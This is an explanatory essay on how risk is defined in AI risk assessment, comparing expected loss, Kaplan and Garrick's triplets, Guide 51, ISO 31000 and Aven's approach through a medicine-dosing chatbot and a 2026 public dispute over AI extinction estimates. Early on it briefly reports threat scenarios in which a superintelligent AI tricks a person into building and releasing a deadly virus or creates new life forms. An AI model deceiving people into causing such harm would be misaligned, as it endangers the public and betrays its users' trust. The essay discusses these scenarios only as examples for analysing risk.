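# Is risk a cause plus a harm? Definitions of risk in AI risk assessment and the demand for a causal pathway

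## The parts of a risk statement: source, pathway, likelihood and harm

AI risk assessment means working out what harm artificial intelligence systems could do, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. Companies do it before they release a model, regulators do it when they write rules, and researchers do it in public argument. They often reach different results. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, reports continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Some of this disagreement is about facts, such as what the next models will be able to do, and some is about what "risk" means and what a person must show before "AI could cause X" states a risk rather than merely a fear.

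Newspapers took up the question in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned because he thought its work too dangerous. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years above 10%. *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, from Scripps News, reported several views on how this could happen. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that expects advanced AI to kill everyone, offered a few possibilities, including an AI that makes new life forms in an automated laboratory. He did not put much confidence in any of them, because he thinks an AI that had improved itself far enough would find methods beyond human imagination. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, called this kind of reasoning "handwaving". He said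 it was good enough for a debate, but lawmakers need a chain of physical evidence and measurable consequences. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, wanted claims that somebody could prove or disprove.

Coxon conceded part of the point when he wrote that specific scenarios are "very difficult to convey", in a post that Gulf News quoted in *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*. In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two veterans of environmental controversies agreed with Xing on method ("p(doom)" is the nickname for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe). They had learned from experience to examine the pathways to a catastrophe, and the assumptions behind the arithmetic, before trusting a precise-looking number.

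Hubinger's estimate, as Scripps News reported it, includes a cause, a harm and a number, but no route from the cause to the harm. In the same story, Thomas Larsen of the forecasting group AI Futures Project suggested that a much smarter AI could trick a person into building a deadly virus and releasing it. His scenario includes a cause, a route and a harm, but he gave no number and said only that it was conceivable.

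### Hazard, exposure, pathway and harm

A hazard is a source of possible harm, considered apart from how likely the harm is. The standard illustration comes from two risk analysts, Stan Kaplan and John Garrick, who wrote in the first issue of the journal of the Society for Risk Analysis. The ocean, Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, observed, is a hazard. Anyone who tries to cross it in a rowboat runs a great risk, while a passenger on the liner Queen Elizabeth runs a small one. The hazard is the same and the risk is different, because the liner is a safeguard. They wrote the relation as

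risk = hazard / safeguards

which is a picture and not a sum anybody could work out. It does make one thing plain: more safeguards shrink the risk, but no quantity of them brings it to zero. Kaplan and Garrick also counted simple awareness as a safeguard. A driver who knows about the hole in the road around the corner runs less risk than one who does not.

Harm is damage to people, property, the environment or anything else of value. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue for people who write AI safety standards, counts slow social developments as harms along with sudden events. Uncertainty without possible harm is not risk. Kaplan and Garrick imagined an heir who does not know whether the estate will be worth one million dollars or two; nobody would say that this heir faces a risk. The size of a harm is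 its severity, and one number may not capture it. For example, *The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) lists the consequences of a fire or explosion as $100,000, two injuries, environmental problems and embarrassment.

A hazard does harm only if something of value is within its reach. That something is the exposure. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, uses a formula that gives exposure a place of its own:

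R = H × E × V

Here H is the probability that the hazard strikes, E is the value of what it could strike, and V is the vulnerability of that thing to the hazard. If any of the three is zero, so is the risk. A storm over empty sea, for example, threatens nobody. The formula also includes exposure, which the ocean example leaves out. A liner carries far more people than a rowboat, so its exposure is greater and the harm is much worse if it sinks. Each passenger faces less risk on the liner, but whether the total risk is also smaller depends on how rarely liners sink.

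Benthall then asks what hazard people mean when they talk about extinction, and finds the usual answer, "AI", too vague to assess. Khlaaf (2023) had made a related complaint three years before the September dispute. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* argues that general-purpose models have so many possible applications that nobody can assess their risk without first specifying the conditions in which a model will operate. On this view, assessors need to define a hazard as a system together with a particular use.

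The causal pathway is the sequence of events by which the hazard would lead to the harm. Kaplan pictured it as a departure from a plan. An analyst first describes what happens when everything goes right, then considers an initiating event, where things depart from the plan. From there, the possible courses of events branch until each reaches an end state. Different initiating events can lead to the same end state, so a single harm may have many pathways.

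A pathway can exist without anybody being able to describe it. Under the definitions Gipiškis and colleagues use, the source of a risk is always causally upstream of the harm, so some pathway must exist, but nobody has to know what it is. Engineers routinely deal with cases where the hazard and the harm are known but the pathway is not. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson explains that they would rather replace a flammable material than surround it with fire extinguishers, because as long as the material is there, an unforeseen chain of events can set it alight.

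Suppose a company offers a chatbot that answers questions about doses of medicine. The hazard is the chatbot in this use, because it can give a wrong dose. One pathway runs as follows.

1. A parent asks how much of a liquid fever medicine to give a small child.
2. The chatbot states a dose that would suit an adult.
3. The parent believes the answer and does not compare it with the label.
4. The child swallows the overdose.
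5. The overdose damages the child's liver.

The liver damage is the harm. The exposure is everyone who takes or gives medicine on the chatbot's advice. Small children are more vulnerable because a dose that an adult would tolerate can injure them. The label on the bottle and a pharmacist are both safeguards. Other pathways start from the same hazard. A patient might stop taking a heart medicine because the chatbot understated the dose, or the chatbot might miss a dangerous combination of two drugs. This description is quite detailed, but it doesn't include whether the harm would happen once a week or never.

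### Five senses of "risk"

Everyday English does little to help decide whether the example, as it stands, describes a risk, and specialists have not agreed on a definition either. When the Society for Risk Analysis was new, it set up a committee to define the word. Kaplan told the society's annual meeting in 1996 that the committee worked for four years and then gave up, advising each author to choose a definition and explain it clearly. Kaplan himself thought that half the problems in the world come from people using the same word with different meanings, and the other half from people using different words with the same meaning.

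Hansson distinguishes five meanings of "risk" that are widely used across disciplines. The table applies them to the dosing chatbot, and the smoking examples in it are Hansson's.

| Meaning of "risk" | General example | The dosing chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| An unwanted event that may or may not occur | Lung cancer is one of the risks that smokers face | Liver damage in a child |
| The cause of such an event | Smoking is a major health risk | The chatbot |
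| The probability of such an event | The risk that a smoking-related disease shortens a smoker's life is about 50% | The chance that a child comes to harm in this way |
| The expected value of such an event: its probability times its severity | The statistically expected number of deaths from a possible accident | The expected number of injured children in a year |
| The fact that someone decides under known probabilities | A bet on a fair die | A clinic's choice to offer the chatbot when it knows how often the answers are wrong |

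"Risk" has a qualitative meaning when it refers to an event or a cause, and a quantitative one when it refers to a probability or an expected value. The remaining meaning, a decision under known probabilities, differs from the others because it describes the situation of the person choosing. Decision theorists contrast it with a decision under uncertainty, where the probabilities are missing or incomplete. Hansson doubts that the contrast is sharp outside textbooks, because people almost never know a probability for certain, and treating a real choice as one with known odds simplifies it.

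Writers on AI use several of these meanings at once. Gipiškis and colleagues reserve "risk" for the combination of a harm's probability and severity, and call a cause a "risk source", which is roughly a hazard. They point out that other databases use "risks" for roughly what they call risk sources, and that some writers use "risk" for the unwanted event. Khlaaf found "hazard", "risk" and "threat" used interchangeably in the AI literature, though safety engineers distinguish them. Her example starts from a hazard, a language model whose output encodes bias that harms some groups more than others. To turn this into a risk, she adds a severity ("critical", with possible injuries to several people) and a likelihood ("occasional", between one in a thousand and one in ten). She only outlines how biased output could lead to injury, by mentioning incitement and radicalization in the severity entry.

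In public debate, statements of AI risk very often consist of a cause and a harm, such as "chatbots could poison children" or "AI could end humanity". They combine two of Hansson's meanings of risk, the cause and the unwanted event, but leave out probability. The word "could" only means that the likelihood is above zero. If Kaplan and Garrick are right that safeguards never bring a risk to zero, almost any statement of this kind about a real hazard is true. "The ocean could drown the passengers" is true of both the liner and the rowboat, so it doesn't help anyone choose between them.

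Describing a pathway does not supply the missing likelihood either. Kaplan and Garrick formally define risk as a set of triplets, each containing a scenario, its probability and its damage, and they note in a footnote that the same list without the probabilities defines hazard. By that definition, a cause, a detailed pathway and a harm with no probability describe a hazard. Larsen's story of the tricked laboratory worker is therefore a hazard, and so is the dosing chatbot as described so far.

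"Cause plus harm" still fits ordinary English, in which a risk is just something bad that may happen. Hansson cites linguistic evidence that the technical definitions have had virtually no effect on this usage. The formula is also a useful starting point in technical work. Gipiškis and colleagues offer their catalogue as a checklist to help assessors overlook fewer sources of harm, and they say they don't mean to imply that the items are equally likely or severe. Someone still has to supply the likelihood afterwards, and people also mean different things by "likelihood".

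### Frequency and degree of belief

A likelihood can be a frequency or a degree of belief. A frequency is the share of repeated trials in which something happens. For example, an auditor could put ten thousand dosing questions to the chatbot and count the wrong answers. A degree of belief is how confident someone is, given what they know, and it applies even to events that happen once or not at all, such as Kaplan's example of a mission to Mars. Frequency fits such cases badly. As the philosopher Alan Hájek explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), a coin tossed exactly once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, whether it is fair or bent. To give degrees of belief a common scale, Kaplan and Garrick imagine a basket with a thousand numbered coupons. Before a blind draw, a person has a certain confidence that the coupon will bear the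 number 632 or lower, and Kaplan and Garrick call this confidence "probability 0.632". If the same person then gives a horse a 0.632 probability of winning, everyone knows how much confidence that expresses. Another common measure is the price at which someone would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet that pays one unit if the event happens.

Writers on probability disagree about how far evidence determines a degree of belief. Kaplan and Garrick hold that two rational people with identical information must arrive at the same figure, whatever their temperament. Hájek describes a more permissive school, which requires only that a person's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability and be updated on new evidence in the prescribed way. On that view, two people can look at the same facts, disagree widely, and both be rational. This dispute matters much more for Hubinger's 10% than for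 the chatbot, where counting will eventually settle the argument. AI as Normal Technology, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, objects that extinction by AI has no reference class, that is, no set of comparable past cases from which to take a frequency. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, likewise finds little empirical evidence about AI catastrophes, and says that experts often rely on their best guesses instead. Measuring belief by bets is also difficult here, because nobody could collect the winnings from a bet that the world will end. Hájek mentions a man in Britain who placed such a bet at the solar eclipse of 1999, for a payout of a million pounds.

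This raises four questions. What do the standard definitions of risk require besides a cause and a harm? Does someone have to identify the causal pathway, as Xing wants, or can a harm be likely even if nobody can say how it would happen? If a likelihood can be a degree of belief, does the risk itself depend on who assesses it, and what role does perception play? And how does each definition apply to a harm as large as human extinction, which has no past cases to count and would leave nobody to correct the estimate?

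## What the standard definitions of risk require

A claim that AI could harm somebody can include a cause, a pathway from the cause to the harm, a probability, and the harm itself. The standard definitions of risk differ in how many of these they require. Two claims from the September dispute are useful for testing the definitions, because Hubinger gave a probability but no pathway, while Larsen described a pathway without giving its probability.

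### Expected loss

Engineers often define risk as the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by its consequences. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a textbook chapter for engineering students, extends this to several scenarios by adding up the products:

E(d) = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + … + pₙdₙ

Here p is the probability of a scenario and d is its damage. The sum is the expected loss, which is in euros per year if the probabilities are per year and the damage is in euros.

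The formula has no term for a cause. *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018) lists several measures of this type, including the fatal accident rate, the expected number of deaths per 100 million hours of exposure. A company with a long record can estimate that rate by dividing deaths by hours, even if nobody knows why the workers died. The formula does require a number for every probability and a common unit for every harm, which is awkward when the harms include deaths, polluted rivers and lost money.

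Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, explains that when a failure has never happened, and so has left no record to estimate from, an analyst works out the probability of the events that would have to combine to produce it. The probability that A and B both happen is the probability of A times the probability of B given A. The analyst uses a pathway to find the probability, but the definition of risk still doesn't include one.

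### Scenarios, probabilities and damages

Kaplan and Garrick start from three questions about any planned course of action.

1. What can go wrong?
2. How likely is it?
3. If it does happen, what are the consequences?

The analyst answers them in a table with one row per scenario. Each row is a triplet (s, p, x), where s identifies or describes the scenario, p is its probability and x is the damage. On their definition the whole table is the risk:

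R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

The first question makes a pathway part of the definition, but the analyst decides how much of it to describe. One of Kaplan and Garrick's examples of a scenario is simply "pipe break", which covers breaks of many kinds and sizes. According to Paté-Cornell, analysts need such broad classes because spelling out every detail would produce too many scenarios to manage. Kaplan and Garrick even allow a last row called "other", for everything nobody has thought of, which has a probability but no description.

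Suppose a warehouse owner lists three things that could go wrong in a year, with the damage from each in thousands of euros. The scenarios do not overlap, so the owner can add their probabilities.

| Scenario | Probability | Damage | Probability × damage | Probability of at least this damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burst pipe | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1101 |
| Fire | 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 0.0101 |
| Explosion | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.0001 |

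The expected loss is 0.1 + 1 + 1 = 2.1, or €2,100 a year. The last column adds up the probabilities from the bottom to give the exceedance probabilities. The chance of losing at least 10,000 is 0.0001, the chance of losing at least 100 is 0.0001 + 0.01 = 0.0101, and the chance of losing anything is 0.1101. Plotted against damage, these probabilities form a staircase that descends to the right. Kaplan and Garrick smooth the staircase into a line, which they call the risk curve, because real fires come in all sizes. TU Delft traces the best-known version, which measures damage in deaths, to nuclear safety work in the 1960s.

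The owner loses nothing in about 89 years out of 100 and loses 1, 100 or 10,000 in the others, so no year has a loss equal to the expected 2.1. The owner could not learn that figure from careful bookkeeping either. Explosions account for almost half of the expected loss, but the chance of one in a whole century is only about 1%. If many owners each kept books for a hundred years, nearly all would record no explosion, and those owners' losses would average about 1.1 a year.

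A second warehouse has only one scenario, a fire with probability 0.021 and damage of 100. Its expected loss is also 2.1.

| | At least 1 | At least 100 | At least 10,000 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First warehouse | 0.1101 | 0.0101 | 0.0001 | 2.1 |
| Second warehouse | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0 | 2.1 |

The first warehouse is about five times as likely to lose something and is the only one that can lose 10,000, but the second is about twice as likely to lose 100 or more. If a €10 million loss would bankrupt the owner, they have good reason to prefer the second. An insurer with thousands of warehouses might not care, because its yearly losses will be much closer to the average. Paté-Cornell calls expected value a "simple but insufficient" definition of risk because it doesn't help people who give extra weight to the worst outcomes.

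Expected loss is also a poor guide to spending. Halving either the probability of a fire or the probability of an explosion reduces the first warehouse's expected loss to 1.6, even though the first measure prevents one fire every couple of centuries and the second prevents one catastrophe every twenty thousand years.

Kaplan and Garrick therefore find "probability times consequence" misleading and prefer "probability and consequence". Multiplication equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They accept that an analyst can reduce a curve to one number, for instance by deciding how much worse a large loss is than a small one and averaging on that scale, but they warn that this loses a great deal of information. When two curves cross, as the warehouses' curves do, someone has to decide how to weigh large losses against small ones before either risk can be called greater.

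If the owner strikes out the probability column, a list of pairs remains:

H = {(sᵢ, xᵢ)}

Kaplan and Garrick's footnote defines hazard as this set. For the first warehouse, the set consists of (burst pipe, 1), (fire, 100) and (explosion, 10,000), and it would be the same if explosions happened every week. If Larsen added twenty more steps to the story of the virus, it would still be a hazard, not a risk, because the steps would lengthen s without supplying p.

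The footnote doesn't quite fit the rest of their paper. Elsewhere they treat a hazard as a source of danger, such as the ocean, which is the same for a rowboat as for a liner. But the pairs differ between the two vessels, since a sinking rowboat can drown a handful of people and a sinking liner can drown thousands. Neither use of "hazard" includes likelihood.

Kaplan and Garrick have no name for the opposite omission, a probability and a damage with no scenario, but their own risk curve has this form. It plots cumulative probability against damage and leaves out the scenarios. They also write that the curve itself is the risk. If so, two analysts who reached the same curve from entirely different scenarios would agree about the risk but still disagree about what to do, because sprinklers help against a fire and not against a burst pipe.

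### Uncertainty about the frequencies

When analysts present a risk curve, someone always asks how confident they are in it. Kaplan and Garrick at first found the question puzzling, because the probabilities in the curve already express confidence, and it is hard to say how confident one is in one's own confidence. But they thought the question had some merit, and answered it with what they call the second-level definition of risk.

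It depends on the difference between a frequency and a degree of belief. Imagine that the owner could run the same warehouse for millions of years and count the explosions. The count would give a frequency, φ, and φ would be a measured fact. Nobody has run the experiment, so the analyst can only have beliefs about φ, which take the form of a probability distribution p(φ). The risk becomes

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ(φᵢ), xᵢ)}

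and if the damage is uncertain as well, the distribution covers both.

Suppose the frequency of explosions depends on a gas valve that nobody has inspected. If the valve is sound, the frequency is 0.00001 a year; if it is faulty, the frequency is 0.00091. The analyst is 90% confident that it is sound. The average is 0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.00091 = 0.0001, which is the probability in the original table, so the first-level list has not changed and the expected loss is still 2.1. But the second-level list now shows that the long-run loss is either 1.2 or 10.2 a year, and an inspection would show which.

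Each possible frequency has its own risk curve, so a full analysis produces a family of curves. For every level of damage, the 90% curve gives a frequency that the analyst is 90% sure the true frequency does not exceed. Of the standard definitions, the second-level one is the most demanding about probability, but it requires no more about the pathway than the first-level one.

### Guide 51: a probability of harm

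Many product standards rest on a much shorter definition, from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51. Two international standards organisations produced it for the committees that write safety standards. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adopts this definition for AI, along with the triplets.

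Guide 51's wording includes a probability and a harm but no cause. Taken alone, it would accept the statement that there is a 10% probability that everyone will die within ten years, which does not mention AI. Hubinger's estimate easily meets this definition, but Larsen's story does not. Guide 51 uses the pair (p, x), whereas the footnote on hazard uses (s, x).

Other bodies include the cause in the definition. The *Risk lexicon* from OPSS, the British product safety regulator, defines risk as a function of the level of a hazard and the likelihood that this hazard will cause harm. Under this definition, a probability of harm from no particular source would not be a risk. The US National Academies' *Understanding Risk* is looser, saying that a description of risk usually identifies what could suffer harm, the hazard that might cause it, and how likely that is.

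Guide 51 brings the cause back in at the assessment stage. Under a note to the definition, the probability of harm includes exposure to a hazardous situation, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. The procedure is as follows.

1. Identify the likely users of the product, including vulnerable ones, and anyone else it affects.
2. Identify the intended use and assess the misuse that one can reasonably foresee.
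3. Identify each hazard, from installation to disposal, including foreseeable hazardous situations and events.
4. Estimate and evaluate the risk from the hazards identified.
5. If the risk is not tolerable, reduce it until it is.

An assessor who has reached the fourth step has identified a cause and at least the outline of a pathway. For the dosing chatbot, the exposure is a parent asking for a dose, the hazardous event is a wrong answer, and the harm follows if the parent does not check the label. ISO/IEC do not require every link in between. They also allow assessors to evaluate a risk by comparing similar products, without knowing the mechanism.

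A hazard that nobody has identified still creates a risk under the definition, since the harm has a probability whether or not an assessor has found the source. However, the procedure has no step at which anyone could estimate that risk. Guide 51 is not quite consistent about such hazards. ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, but they also explain that "safe" means protected from *recognized* hazards that are likely to cause harm. A toy with poisonous paint that no chemist has tested would count as safe under this explanation, even though it is unsafe under the definition of safety. ISO/IEC are closer to the definition when they advise people who draft standards that a product without a history of accidents does not necessarily have a low risk.

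Both sides of the September dispute could therefore cite Guide 51. Hubinger's 10% meets the guide's definition of risk. Xing could reply that the guide's procedure has to start from an identified hazard, and that "AI" alone is too vague to be one, as Benthall complained.

### ISO 31000: effects on objectives

Companies that manage risk of every kind often use a different standard, ISO's *Risk management* (2018), or ISO 31000. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", where an effect is a deviation from what one expected and can be good, bad or both.

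Read literally, the ISO 31000 definition requires none of the four elements, not even the harm. Kaplan and Garrick held that the heir who did not know whether the estate was worth one million dollars or two faced no risk, but under ISO 31000 the heir does face one if the plan was to buy a house for $1.5 million. ISO mentions risk sources, events, consequences and likelihood only in a note, as the terms in which people usually express risk. The likelihood may be objective or subjective, and stated in numbers or words. Hubinger's estimate and Larsen's story would both qualify, because human extinction would certainly interfere with somebody's objectives.

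The word "objectives" causes more difficulty than the missing probability. If a chatbot's bad advice injures a child, the injury counts as a risk to the company that sells the chatbot only if it affects one of the company's objectives, such as protecting its reputation, making money or meeting a stated aim of harming nobody. Touzet and colleagues set ISO 31000 aside for advanced AI partly because they regard it as a standard for an organisation's own risks, while the risks of AI fall on society. They add that many experts object to counting possible gains as risk. The first objection is not decisive, since ISO allows objectives at different levels and a government could adopt some for a whole country. But somebody has to set the objectives before there is any risk to assess. The definition may also change in the next edition, a draft of which, ISO's *Risk management* (2026), reached the committee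 stage in January.

### Threats and hazards in security and climate work

Security definitions come closest to requiring a causal pathway. A collection of definitions from the German research organisation Fraunhofer includes one from the International Atomic Energy Agency, in which risk is the potential that a threat will exploit the vulnerabilities of an asset and thereby harm the organisation. The word "thereby" means that the harm must result from the threat exploiting a vulnerability. The agency mentions likelihood only when it explains how to measure risk.

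Security analysts often turn these elements into a product:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability that somebody attempts an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attempt succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. With one attempt every ten years, one success in five attempts and a loss of €1 million, the risk is 0.1 × 0.2 × 1,000,000 = €20,000 a year. This is again expected loss, but with the probability split into threat and vulnerability. Fraunhofer also lists a less demanding NATO definition, which requires only the possibility of loss, damage or injury.

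The glossary of Switzerland's National Centre for Climate Services (2018) takes its definition of risk from a 2014 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The report defines risk broadly, as the potential for consequences when something of value is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. This definition does not require a named cause or a number. The panel adds that people often use a more specific formula, the probability of hazardous events or trends multiplied by their impacts. Because it includes trends, the formula also covers slow changes, such as a rising sea, that no single event sets off.

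The formula combines hazard, exposure and vulnerability. In Benthall's version, exposure was the value of what a hazard could strike. TU Delft treats all three factors as probabilities, each conditional on the one before (the upright bar means "given"):

P(N, E, H) = P(H) × P(E | H) × P(N | E, H)

In the textbook's flood example, H is a high water level, E is a breach of the dike caused by the high water, and N is the number of deaths once the dike has broken. Suppose high water comes once in a hundred years, the dike then fails one time in twenty, and a breach kills 200 people on average. The expected number of deaths is 0.01 × 0.05 × 200 = 0.1 a year. The three factors describe a short pathway in which the water rises, the dike breaks and people drown. A critic who thinks the total is too high can say which of the three numbers is wrong, but couldn't if given only the estimate of 0.1 deaths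 a year.

TU Delft points out that the same three words still help people discuss a complicated problem when figures are unavailable. People can then use them to identify a source of danger and who is in its way, without specifying a probability. The two fields also define "vulnerability" differently, in security as a weakness that an attacker can use and in flood work as how badly people suffer once the water has reached them.

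### Uncertainty in place of probability

Terje Aven, a risk researcher at the University of Stavanger, thinks the definition of risk should not include probability. Aven (2010) defines risk as (A, C, U), where A stands for initiating events such as a gas leak, C for their consequences, and U for the uncertainty about whether A will happen and what C will be. He treats probability as an imperfect tool for expressing U. To describe a risk, an analyst gives A, C and U together with the probabilities, P, and the background knowledge, K, that the probabilities are based on.

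Aven gives the example of a risk analyst in the 1970s who has to estimate the chance that a diver in the offshore oil industry will develop health problems over the next 30 years. The analyst has no strong evidence that such problems are likely, so he assigns a probability of 1%. Many divers later became seriously ill. The 1% was a fair summary of the evidence, but it did not show how little anyone understood about diving's effects on the body. Under Aven's definition, that ignorance is part of the risk and belongs in the description alongside the 1%.

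Aven also gives the example of a liquefied natural gas plant near Stavanger, where neighbours live less than a kilometre away. He uses illustrative figures to show how a pathway yields probabilities. Gas escapes with probability 0.005. It ignites immediately with probability 0.3, exposing nobody. If it does not, it ignites later with probability 0.2, causing either a fire (probability 0.4) or an explosion (0.6). The fire kills five people and the explosion ten.

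- Five deaths: 0.005 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.00028
- Ten deaths: 0.005 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.00042

The expected number of deaths is 0.0056. A full set of triplets could include all of this, but in Aven's view it would leave out how much the figures depend on assumptions. In the real assessments of the plant, the analysts did the first study before the engineering work had begun. A later study included the engineering details, and its estimated frequency of accidents with at least 100 deaths was 56 times as high. The real analysis also assumed that if a passing ship struck a gas tanker at the quay, the gas would ignite immediately. In the simplified version above, immediate ignition is the only branch in which a fire harms nobody, so such an assumption can remove most of the calculated risk without making the plant safer.

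Kaplan and Garrick's second level already allows for doubt about frequencies, but a distribution over frequencies covers only what the analyst thought to doubt. The analyst who assumed immediate ignition would have drawn a family of curves that all depended on that assumption. Writing the assumption down in K at least lets other people find it.

Aven later led the committee behind the Society for Risk Analysis glossary. The society's first committee had given up on a definition. Aven's committee concluded that agreement on a single definition was unrealistic, so it approved seven, all in words, beginning with "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence". It put the numerical versions in a separate list of ways to measure or describe risk. That list includes expected loss and the triplets, with the comment that none of these "can be viewed as risk itself".

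This contradicts Kaplan and Garrick, for whom the table of triplets is the risk. It also reverses the conclusion about Larsen. A virus that an AI tricks somebody into making is a possible unfortunate occurrence, so it is a risk by the glossary's first definition, even if nobody has given it a probability. But by that definition nearly everything else is a risk too, including a meteorite landing on the laboratory. Judging whether one risk is greater than another requires the list of measures, most of which include a probability.

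One of the descriptions of risk that Aven and colleagues list consists of the consequences, a measure of uncertainty, and the background knowledge behind both, including a judgement of how strong that knowledge is. Hubinger's 10% estimate, on its own, supplies only the first two. The background knowledge could be a causal pathway, but it could equally be a track record, a comparison with other technologies, or an argument about how hard such systems are to control.

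### The requirements side by side

| Definition | Cause | Pathway | Probability | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | No | No | Yes, as a number | Yes, in a single unit |
| Triplets (Kaplan and Garrick) | Only as part of a scenario | Yes, though a label is enough | Yes; at the second level, a distribution over frequencies | Yes |
| Hazard pairs (Kaplan and Garrick) | Only as part of a scenario | Yes, though a label is enough | No | Yes |
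| Guide 51, definition | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Guide 51, procedure | Yes, each hazard | In outline | Yes | Yes |
| ISO 31000 | No | No | No, only uncertainty | No, gains count too |
| Security (atomic energy agency) | Yes, a threat | Yes, the use of a weakness | Only when measuring | Yes |
| Climate, broad definition | No | No | No, only uncertainty | Yes, to something of value |
| Hazard, exposure, vulnerability | Yes | In outline | Yes in the formula, no in discussion | Yes |
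| (A, C, U) (Aven) | An initiating event | No | No, only uncertainty | Yes |
| Glossary (Aven and colleagues) | An activity, in a wide sense | No | No | At least one unwanted outcome |

A cause plus a harm is enough to meet some of the verbal definitions of risk, but none of the quantitative ones. None of the definitions requires a complete chain of events of the kind Xing asked for. Even Kaplan and Garrick's triplets require only a named scenario, with no minimum length, so "AI wipes out humanity" could be a row in their table, with Hubinger's 10% as its probability.

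Touzet and colleagues define AI risk by likelihood and severity. They ask for much more than a name, but only at the later stage of risk modelling, which consists of laying out the causal steps from hazard to harm and then estimating how likely and how harmful each scenario is. In their view, both steps are needed, because estimates cannot give a comprehensive picture without scenarios, and people need the estimates to weigh one option against another. This makes the pathway part of the evidence for a claim of risk, so anyone who demands a pathway has to argue that the claim cannot be well supported without it.

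## Reasons for requiring an identified causal pathway

Xing's request for a chain of physical evidence and measurable consequences combines several demands. Someone who says a claim of AI risk needs a causal pathway may be making any of four demands, some much harder to meet than others.

| Demand | What would meet it for the dosing chatbot |
|---|---|
| Existence: some pathway leads from the hazard to the harm | The chatbot's answers can injure a child somehow, whether or not anyone knows how |
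| Description: somebody can say what the pathway is | The account of the parent, the adult dose and the unread label |
| Evidence: observations support the steps | Tests of the chatbot's answers, a survey of what parents do with them, hospital records |
| Probability: each step has a number | The share of answers that are dangerous, the share of those that parents follow, and the share of overdoses that injure |

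Requiring only that a causal pathway exist adds almost nothing, because anyone who says that AI could cause a harm already implies that one exists. The requirement matters only when a critic can show that there is no pathway. For example, a chatbot with no users cannot tell a parent the wrong dose of a medicine, however bad its answers are.

An assessment can meet any one of the other three demands without meeting all of them. Larsen described a pathway but gave neither evidence nor a number. An expert can assign a probability to a step from judgement alone, and a laboratory can collect good evidence about a step without anyone using it to estimate a probability. OpenAI's 2025 framework made an identifiable pathway a condition for tracking a severe harm, which is a demand for description. Xing seems to want evidence as well. The arguments for requiring a pathway also support different demands,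 so an argument for one may not justify the others.

### Estimating the likelihood

One argument is that without a pathway there is nothing to estimate.

1. Nobody can compare a risk with other risks, or with the cost of reducing it, without some idea of its likelihood.
2. A harm that has never happened has left no record from which to take a frequency.
3. The only other way to find its likelihood is to combine the likelihoods of the events that would produce it.
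4. Nobody can do that without first saying what the events are.

If all four premises are true, someone assessing a new harm needs both a description and probabilities. Touzet and colleagues hold roughly this view. They write that a meaningful probabilistic analysis is impossible without a coherent scenario, because the scenario shows how the events depend on one another.

To make such an estimate for the dosing chatbot, suppose people ask it a million questions a year, 0.1% of its answers are dangerous, parents follow 5% of those without checking, and 10% of the resulting overdoses injure a child.

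| Step | Share | Cases per year |
|---|---|---|
| Someone asks about a dose | | 1,000,000 |
| The chatbot gives a dangerous answer | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| The parent follows it unchecked | 5% | 50 |
| The overdose injures the child | 10% | 5 |

The total is 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 5 injuries a year. Halving any of the shares cuts the total to 2.5, so the company can choose whichever step is cheapest to change. But a change to one step can affect another. If the company halves the share of dangerous answers, parents may trust the chatbot more. If they then follow 10% of the dangerous answers unchecked instead of 5%, the total is back at 5.

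Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, gives a general form of this calculation as part of a method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, which nobody has yet validated empirically. For a given system, the expected loss each time someone uses it is

E(L) = P(F) × P(H | F) × E(S | H, F)

Here F is a technical failure, H is harm that gets past the safeguards, and S is the severity of that harm. Each factor is conditional on the earlier events. The 5% must therefore be the share of parents who don't check the label after a *dangerous* answer, which may differ from the share who don't check in general. Suppose the chatbot mostly goes wrong on hurried, badly worded questions, and 20% of the parents who ask those questions don't check. There would then be 20 injuries a year, and an analyst who used the general figure would underestimate them by a factor of four.

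Srivastava distinguishes failure from harm because harm can also occur without a technical failure. For example, the chatbot may give the right dose in millilitres to a parent who measures it in teaspoons. The calculation above omits the resulting injury, as well as injury to the patient who stops taking a heart medicine on the chatbot's advice, so its single-pathway figure is a minimum for the whole risk. If those two pathways add two injuries a year, the total is 7, and halving one step in the original pathway reduces it only to 4.5.

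The third premise is the most doubtful. Hospitals could count children whose parents had followed a chatbot's advice and arrive at 5 a year without studying any of the steps. Doctors have similarly recognised some causes of disease before they understood the mechanism. For harms with no record, people can still judge the total directly, as Hubinger did. A defender of pathways can reply that a pathway lets critics challenge each step separately, as in the flood example.

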